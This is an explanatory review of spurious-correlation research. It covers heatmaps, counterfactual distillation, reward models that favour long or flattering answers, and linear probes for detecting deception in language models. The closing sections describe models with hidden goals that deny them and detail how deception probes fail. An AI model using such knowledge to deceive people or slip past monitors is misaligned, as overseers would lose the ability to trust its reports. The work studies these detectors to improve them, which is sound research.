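Published examples of heatmaps often show a cue that the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heatmaps when the developer does not suspect a cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of training images. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if no cue changed more than 10%.

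The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the network depended on it, heatmaps from four methods were fairly similar to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag (0.65 to 0.81). But heatmaps for normal networks also resembled this ideal (0.46 to 0.61), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

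A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. For these images, the similarity between the heatmaps of dependent and normal networks was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the problem, but values below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity on their scale, so the heatmaps did differ for three methods. That difference is of little use to a developer who has no normal network to compare with.

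The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that depended on a cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with heatmaps, with a list of influential training images, or with concept activation, which measures how strongly predictions respond to a concept the user specifies. Explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues, the median fell to 2 with concept activation and stayed at 3 with the other two methods. But people can only use concept activation to test concepts that someone has thought of.

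*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual images to correct the classifier as well as to examine it. A "teacher", normally a human expert, judges the images:

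1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Generate counterfactuals for its training and validation images.
3. Ask the teacher for the correct class of each counterfactual.
4. If the correct class has not changed, add the image to the data with its original label.
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged data.

A false counterfactual for an image of a camel on sand might replace the sand with grass until the classifier predicts "cow". The teacher still labels the image a camel, so CFKD adds a camel on grass to the training data. This creates the rare examples that Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) need from the start, and nobody has to name the cue in advance.

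Adding false counterfactuals to the data can greatly reduce the weight of a spurious feature. Suppose that in each of two classes, 392 images have the feature's usual value and 8 have the other value. The feature then shifts the log-odds by ln(392/8) = 3.9. If each of the 392 images yields one false counterfactual that reverses the feature, each class has 392 images with the usual value and 400 with the other, and the shift falls to almost zero.

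*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) tests CFKD on data with few examples of one class. The rarer class had 100 images and the other had ten times as many. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of rare-class predictions that are correct. CFKD raised the score from 77.6% to 89.6% for recognising smiles, but only from 87.8% to 92.0% for recognising cancer in tissue samples.

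### A comparison with eight rare images

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods under difficult conditions. They used five collections of images:

| Collection | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | is the small square dark or bright? | brightness of the background |
| Smiling (celebrity portraits) | is the person smiling? | boldness of a watermark |
| Blond (celebrity portraits) | is the person blond? | gender |
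| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | does the tissue contain breast cancer? | colour tint, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | is the follicle growing? | size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes, which left two rare groups. In the other, the feature was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, which left one rare group. Every rare group had eight training and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 117 of its 1,507 images in the smallest group.

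Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first estimate the direction v in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then removes variation in that direction by replacing each representation a with

a − (v · (a − z))v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average representation of images without the feature. RR-ClArC leaves the representation alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output changes in the direction v.

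The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies on test images. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Before correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
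| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, two rare groups | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, one rare group | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
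| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | **84.1%** | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | **63.4%** | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. RR-ClArC was second overall, followed by P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR. CFKD's worst-group accuracy was only about three points higher than RR-ClArC's, and Group DRO's was about the same as P-ClArC's.

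CFKD's advantage comes mostly from the squares and portraits. On the version of Camelyon17 with one rare group, it did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals but could not work out what was wrong with them. On Follicles, CFKD's lead over DFR was 1.2 points on a test set of about 150 images, or one or two images.

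The conditions were unfavourable to DFR and Group DRO. DFR had to reuse training images because it had no separate ones to learn from. For the eight datasets other than Follicles, these came to 32 images, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly, so there was little to learn from them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. CFKD, by contrast, had a very capable teacher. The researchers replaced the human expert with a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This network evaluated four counterfactuals for each image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images, which would be a lot of work for a pathologist.

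The comparison is also not an independent test of CFKD. Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced the method and of the paper on SCE. Delzer and Bender co-wrote a 2025 follow-up on CFKD, and Hackstein works in the same group at the Technical University of Berlin. The Follicles collection comes from the 2023 paper.

### Unreliable group labels

Usually, nobody has labelled the groups. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels for Squares were almost perfect. For Smiling with two rare groups, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group that actually contained ten, and only six of the 30 had the right watermark. For Blond, SpRAy found no usable groups.

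SpRAy sometimes grouped images by patterns other than the ones it was meant to find. Some of the Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these came from the same class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the tint. The portraits in Blond often clustered by background colour. The classifier may really have used these patterns as additional spurious features, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

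Even the five successes relied heavily on human judgment and prior knowledge. Standard clustering programs almost never found the right groups, so the researchers plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that a developer without this knowledge could have got the same results.

Wrong labels can make a correction useless or harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles. The uncorrected network had scored 72.5% on Follicles. P-ClArC was less sensitive to wrong labels and still improved on the uncorrected network in all five cases.

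### Too few rare cases to choose settings

Wrong labels don't explain all the variation. On Squares with two rare groups, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such differences mainly to the validation set, which they used to choose each method's settings.

With two validation images, a rare group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Trying many settings makes a misleadingly high score more likely. A classifier that correctly labels 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 50 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

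Delzer and Bender saw this happen with P-ClArC, where the developer has to choose the layer at which to remove the spurious feature. On Blond with one rare group, the first layer did best on the validation images, but the sixth gave the best test accuracy. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was no better than choosing at random. Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they have few settings to choose.

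Measuring a rare group's accuracy with a standard error of five points takes about 100 images if the true accuracy is near 50%. If the group makes up 1% of the data, as in most of these datasets, a random validation set would need about 10,000 images, ten times the size of each full dataset. CFKD avoids part of this problem by deciding when to stop training based on the share of counterfactuals that the teacher judges to be true. This requires no group labels, but it depends on realistic counterfactuals and a teacher who can classify them correctly.

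## Reward models that prefer long or flattering answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a classifier, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the scores depend partly on length or flattery, the language model can get higher scores by writing longer or more flattering answers.

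### A classifier of pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the log-odds that A is preferred. Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 13 and 12. Training minimises the average of −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over all pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, so training pushes a reward model to use length for the same reason that it pushes the camel classifier to use sand.

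### How length and flattery become cues

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a preference for longer answers matches about 57% of human choices in two large collections. Knowing only which answer is longer would therefore give log-odds of 0.28 that it was the one chosen, about a tenth of what sand contributed to "camel".

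Scores can rise with length even when the training data do not favour longer answers on average. In Li and colleagues' data, the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). But on a separate benchmark, an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, if the longer answers in the benchmark were better.

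A few examples can be enough to teach a reward model to prefer a format. Li and colleagues added training pairs in which both answers had the same text and the label favoured the one with bold type or a list. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. The resulting reward model chose the bold version of a text 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Only formatting could explain the labels of the added pairs, which is probably why so few had such a large effect.

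An answer can flatter users by agreeing with them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave the correct answer the highest score. When a wrong answer was then added to the user's message as a suggestion, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Why optimisation magnifies a small preference

RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. The best possible result of the training then has a simple form:

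new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose two answers are equally good and the language model is initially equally likely to write either, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.28 higher. That difference corresponds to a 57% chance that the longer answer is preferred. If β is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^2.8, or about 16, so the language model writes it 94% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

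Training also leads the language model to write answers unlike those that people compared, and the reward model's scores may be less reliable for such answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compared an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the model's internal representation. On pairs of solutions to maths problems, the two were correct 67.9% and 66.1% of the time. A language model that solved 66.9% of the problems before RLHF solved 67.8% after training with the ordinary reward model, but only 48.0% after training with InfoRM, because the predicted rewards and the true accuracy diverged during training. This result shows that two reward models with similar accuracy on pairs can have very different effects in training. Li and colleagues saw no such drop when they used InfoRM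 with other language models, so it doesn't always happen with this method.

### Four kinds of correction

The simplest correction is a length penalty, such as subtracting 0.001 times the answer's length from its score. Li and colleagues tested this penalty with two language models on nine benchmarks. The average benchmark result fell from a baseline of 62.8 to 61.4 for one model and rose from a baseline of 55.7 to 56.5 for the other.

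Yang and colleagues try to separate causal from non-causal information inside the reward model. Their method, CausalRM, divides the representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second network predicts people's choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Two other terms in the loss limit how much information the first part can hold and require the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

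CausalRM was correct on 70.1% of the maths pairs, and the language model trained with it solved 74.0% of the problems. To test flattery, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM was only 1.7 points less accurate.

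It is not obvious why the method works. The loss does not distinguish features that cause people's choices from features that merely predict them, and the second network pushes everything predictive, including length, out of the non-causal part. The limit on information in the causal part may explain much of the method's success.

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, requires the developer to name the cue. It maximises

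I(choice; prompt and answers) − λ I(choice; cue),

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. For length, the cue is which of the two answers is longer. In practice, a small network tries to predict the cue from the difference between the answers' internal representations, and the reward model learns to predict people's choices while making the cue hard to recover.

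DIR only lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.53 to 0.47. But the average benchmark results of the two language models rose to 66.2 and 59.3, and one model's answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754. DIR also removed almost all of the preference for formatting, with the reward model choosing bold versions 51.2% of the time and lists 52.0% of the time. Like Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested flattery with a fixed phrase, which is much easier to isolate than agreement with a false claim.

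*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) adjusts a reward model without retraining it. The method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method replaces each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median over 500 examples. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in another.

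The intervention did little to reduce the preference for length. In the second model, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a length penalty raised it to 85.1%. The researchers emphasise that their method avoids the losses that other corrections cause elsewhere, but a method that changes few scores will cause few losses. Language models trained on preferences from the edited reward models improved in most comparisons. In one, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 47.5% to 50.1%.

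### Biases that persist in recent reward models

Fein and colleagues measured length bias with solutions to school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a wordier correct one of about 477. An older reward model often chose the wordy correct solution over the incorrect one but did no better than chance when the correct solution was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

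All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with these words, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also gave higher scores to answers in certain positions in a list, and their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

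To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the internal representations of answers with the biasing feature and of answers without it, and take the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. They then remove all or part of the variation in that direction, much as P-ClArC does for images. The correction reduced the biases for length and doubt and, for some models, the bias for position. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

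The method did not work for agreement with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreement also carries useful information. This is plausible, since an answer that agrees with a well-informed user is usually right.

### How one bias can replace another

Lamparth, Fein and others from the same group argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even a correction that works as intended can make another bias worse. They show how with a formula for a simplified case, in which the features of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of those features. Optimisation then shifts the average features by Σc/β, where c contains the weights and Σ the variances and covariances of the features.

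In an invented example, the two features are length and expressed confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model gives both a weight of 0.2, and β is 0.1. A correction then sets the weight on length to zero. The table shows the shifts, measured in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the original answers | Shift in length, before → after correction | Shift in confidence, before → after correction |
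|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1 → −1 | +1 → +2 |
| 0 | +2 → 0 | +2 → +2 |
| +0.5 | +3 → +1 | +3 → +2 |

In the first row, long answers contain more hedging, so the reward for length also lowered confidence. Removing that reward doubles the shift in confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. Some evidence supports a link between length and hedging, since language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain.

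All three rows use the same reward model and the same correction. Only the original language model differs, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers could give identical results in each case. Lamparth and colleagues call a correction successful if true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes, a substitution if another spurious feature changes and quality does not rise, and an overcorrection if quality falls and no other spurious feature changes. Their first theorem generalizes the example by showing that the same test results can be consistent with all three outcomes, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

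A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other features in answers from the optimised language models. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the developer needs a good measure of quality and a list of features to check, and a feature missing from the list can still change unnoticed.

The researchers also trained a small language model with a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, using four runs for each value of λ. They measured confidence by asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct.

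| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on open questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Without a penalty, the results were close to the original model's, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers interpret this as substitution, with optimisation shifting from length to confidence. But stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so most of the extra calibration error comes from wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether the reward for sounding confident caused the change. The penalty may instead have damaged the model's factual answers, which would be closer to overcorrection. The accuracy at λ = 8 is also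 uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The evidence that a length penalty can do harm that multiple-choice tests miss is stronger than the evidence that one bias replaced another.

Shinoda and colleagues' results contain another hint of substitution. With one of their two reward models, correcting for length raised the average number of exclamation marks in a language model's answers from 0.50 to 0.66 or 0.62, depending on the method. With the other, the average stayed the same or fell.

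A correction can also fail by removing the wrong correlation. One method estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But when a developer generates 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Lamparth and colleagues found that within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative in three models. Fein and colleagues' method reduced the average strength within prompts to 0.04.

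Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases. Twelve reported that the optimised language model gave better answers, with no decline in any setting, but none of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out substitution.

### Length as evidence of quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information. Whether length is then spurious depends on how one defines the word, but corrections that remove length's influence altogether would discard real evidence. The table illustrates this loss with one reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of paired answers, as reported by Shinoda and colleagues.

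| Correction | Better answer is more elaborate | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the average score at each length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Intervention on neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the average score assumes that true quality does not depend on length. It raised accuracy by 30 points where the better answer was plainer, lowered it by 29 points where the better answer was more elaborate, and left overall accuracy unchanged. The milder penalty raised accuracy in the first case by more than it lowered it in the second. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which two other corrections more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

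Expressed confidence is partly informative too. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for statements of high confidence and its ability to identify the correct answer. Fully removing the direction for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where removing half left it unchanged. The second model's preference for confidence had already tracked its accuracy fairly well, so the full correction removed useful information.

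Zero correlation between score and length is therefore the wrong target. Fein and colleagues instead require that length not affect the score when correctness is the same. Developers can test this with counterfactual pairs, such as a short and a wordy version of one solution. By this standard, the correlation of 0.47 that remained after DIR could be too high, too low or about right, because nobody knows how much better the longer answers were.

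For open-ended questions, where correctness is harder to hold fixed, Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing different fractions of the estimated effect of length and measuring the quality of the optimised model's answers each time. If a partial correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong, but if none does, the correction is removing real information. Neither penalty they tested improved factual accuracy, but they tried none smaller than λ = 4.

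## Deception probes trained on narrow data

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. For a list of activations h, it computes

log-odds of "deceptive" = w · h + b,

the same kind of formula that Deep Feature Reweighting fits to a network's last layer. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text lies along it. The language model itself does not change, so probes are cheap to train and run.

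Developers want deception probes because the text of an answer may not reveal whether it is deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the aim as predicting strategic deception without necessarily needing behavioural evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. Only the model that developers trained to pursue that goal is lying, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading their answers.

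A common training method uses pairs of instructions. One tells the model "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Researchers follow each instruction with the same factual statement, inserted as the model's answer, and train the probe to predict which instruction preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. The probe therefore learns to recognise an instruction to deceive, in one format, and the developer hopes that lies told for other reasons look similar inside the model.

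### What AUC measures and what it hides

As with the pneumonia classifiers, researchers usually report a probe's AUC, which here measures how well its scores rank deceptive answers above honest ones. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one, and the deceptive answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank answers in reverse, so its scores still contain information.

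AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a developer has to choose one to use the probe. In the example, catching both deceptive answers means also flagging the honest one that scored 0.6. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold was set to flag at most 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag at most 1%. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 19% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones produces about 50 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches.

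A probe's threshold can be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold for a well-known probe from 2025. Correcting the error lowered the probe's detection rate from the reported figure of at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, to 73.2%.

An overall AUC can also hide a group on which the probe fails, as average accuracy does on Waterbirds. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two language models. It almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies the models were instructed to tell, but it flagged only 9% and 2% of the lies they told without instruction.

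### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which part of the training matters most. They varied the pair of instructions, the collection of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC between the probes, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

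The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

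A single universal probe thus gains 0.032, while matching probes to the type of deception could gain 0.108. The gains from matching varied widely. In a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the standard probe already had an AUC of 0.984, and matching added 0.001. On questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to lie, matching raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697.

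The 0.108 figure is an upper limit, because a probe chosen as the best of many on the test data may owe part of its score to luck. But luck does not explain the whole figure. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types, so that they knew the right probe in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of these sets and was among the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance.

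They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive and that the subject of the statements hardly matters. The 2.5% is weaker evidence for the second conclusion than it appears, because all the training collections consisted of simple factual statements. *Rift* (2026) illustrates the problem. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

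The standard probe's mistakes also suggest that it detects something other than deception. It flagged harmless fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX. A probe trained with instructions to tell outright lies classified the same answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag answers that don't fit the model's assigned role.

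### Training on varied styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether a change of style can make a probe fail. Kumar told four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes trained on the results had AUCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The average AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.76, and was lowest for the largest model, which presumably followed the style instructions most closely.

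In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The averages for these four unseen styles are:

| Training data | 4-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral style, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Neutral style, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Neutral style and four others | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The last row shows that a linear probe trained on varied data can find a signal in the activations that survives a change of style. Most of the recovery in the largest model, however, came before any styles were added. In the second experiment, Kumar used a different layer of this 27-billion-parameter model, and a probe trained only on neutral answers already reached 0.921 (middle row). This contradicts Kumar's conclusion that the model's collapse was entirely due to narrow training data. The fair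 comparison is between the last two rows, where varied styles removed about three quarters of the remaining ranking errors. That is still a large effect, though the probe trained on varied styles also had more training examples.

Even with varied styles in the training data, it is unclear what the probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Kumar's original probes separated these examples from honest answers as well as they separated actual lies from honest answers, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for both. They were therefore detecting the instruction, and the probes trained on varied styles may simply detect it more reliably. A developer could use such a probe to detect that a model is working under deceptive instructions, but not to determine whether the model lied.

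### When two labels always agree

When two properties always occur together in a probe's training data, adding more data of the same kind can't separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true number and the required answer are the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could detect either one, much as a classifier trained on Waterbirds without the rare groups could use either the bird or the background.

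With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. Jayabahu used a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals in every test. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. The low AUC for the truth is thus not evidence that the model had hidden or lost it. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000, but they had about twice as many examples and may have been detecting a stored copy of the number stated in the prompt.

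Ordinary validation does not reveal the ambiguity. In a similar game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both classified every held-out conversation with allies correctly, but their AUCs on conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be without learning its concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". Their procedure for "horse" was:

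1. Train a probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Collect 50 images without a horse that the probe mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second probe that treats these false positives as the positive examples.

The second probe's positive training examples contain no horses. Across the 148 concepts, such "false-positive" probes were still 74% accurate at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

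Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the first probe selected the images for the second. A false positive may also share real features with the concept, as a cow does with a horse. The researchers also ran more direct tests. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. On average, only 16% of the positive contributions to the probe's score came from the part of the image that showed the object. A third test measures how much the score changes after edits that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or removing its colour.

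Probes trained to match the object's outline relied less on the background. The best version was 73% accurate on ordinary images and 61% accurate on images with random backgrounds. A developer who chose between the probes by their accuracy on ordinary images would have rejected it.

### What a test has to vary

To tell whether a probe detects deception or something correlated with it, a test must vary one while keeping the other fixed, or reverse the correlation between them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built several such tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The table combines them with the tests described above.

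| What the probe may detect instead | How to separate it from lying |
|---|---|
| An instruction to deceive | Put true and false answers after the same instructions |
| Style | Have the model give honest and deceptive answers in new styles |
| Disobedience | Ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compare "(13)" with "[11]" |
| An unlikely answer | Show examples that reward wrong answers, so that the false answer becomes the likelier one |
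| Conflict with a character's beliefs | Have the model play someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| The wording of the answer | Compare identical answers from two models, only one of which is lying |

Von Klinski and colleagues applied their tests to eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one. With Llama 3.3 70B, the test for disobedience was the hardest. Nearly all the probes scored below 0.4 because they rated true answers that broke a formatting rule as more deceptive than false answers that followed it. The researchers also had models answer as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One probe uses the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" Its AUC was 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant, but 0.328 when the true and false answers both followed the character's instructions.

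They then trained a new probe on simple facts and added questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, which made the false answer both the obedient and the likely one. The probe scored 1.000 on the tests for disobedience, likelihood and characters' beliefs, and 0.976 on the characters' answers. The scores for disobedience and likelihood were expected because the training data had already separated those properties from the truth. The results for characters are better evidence because the training data contained no characters. But the probe could still rely on cues that these tests don't cover. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

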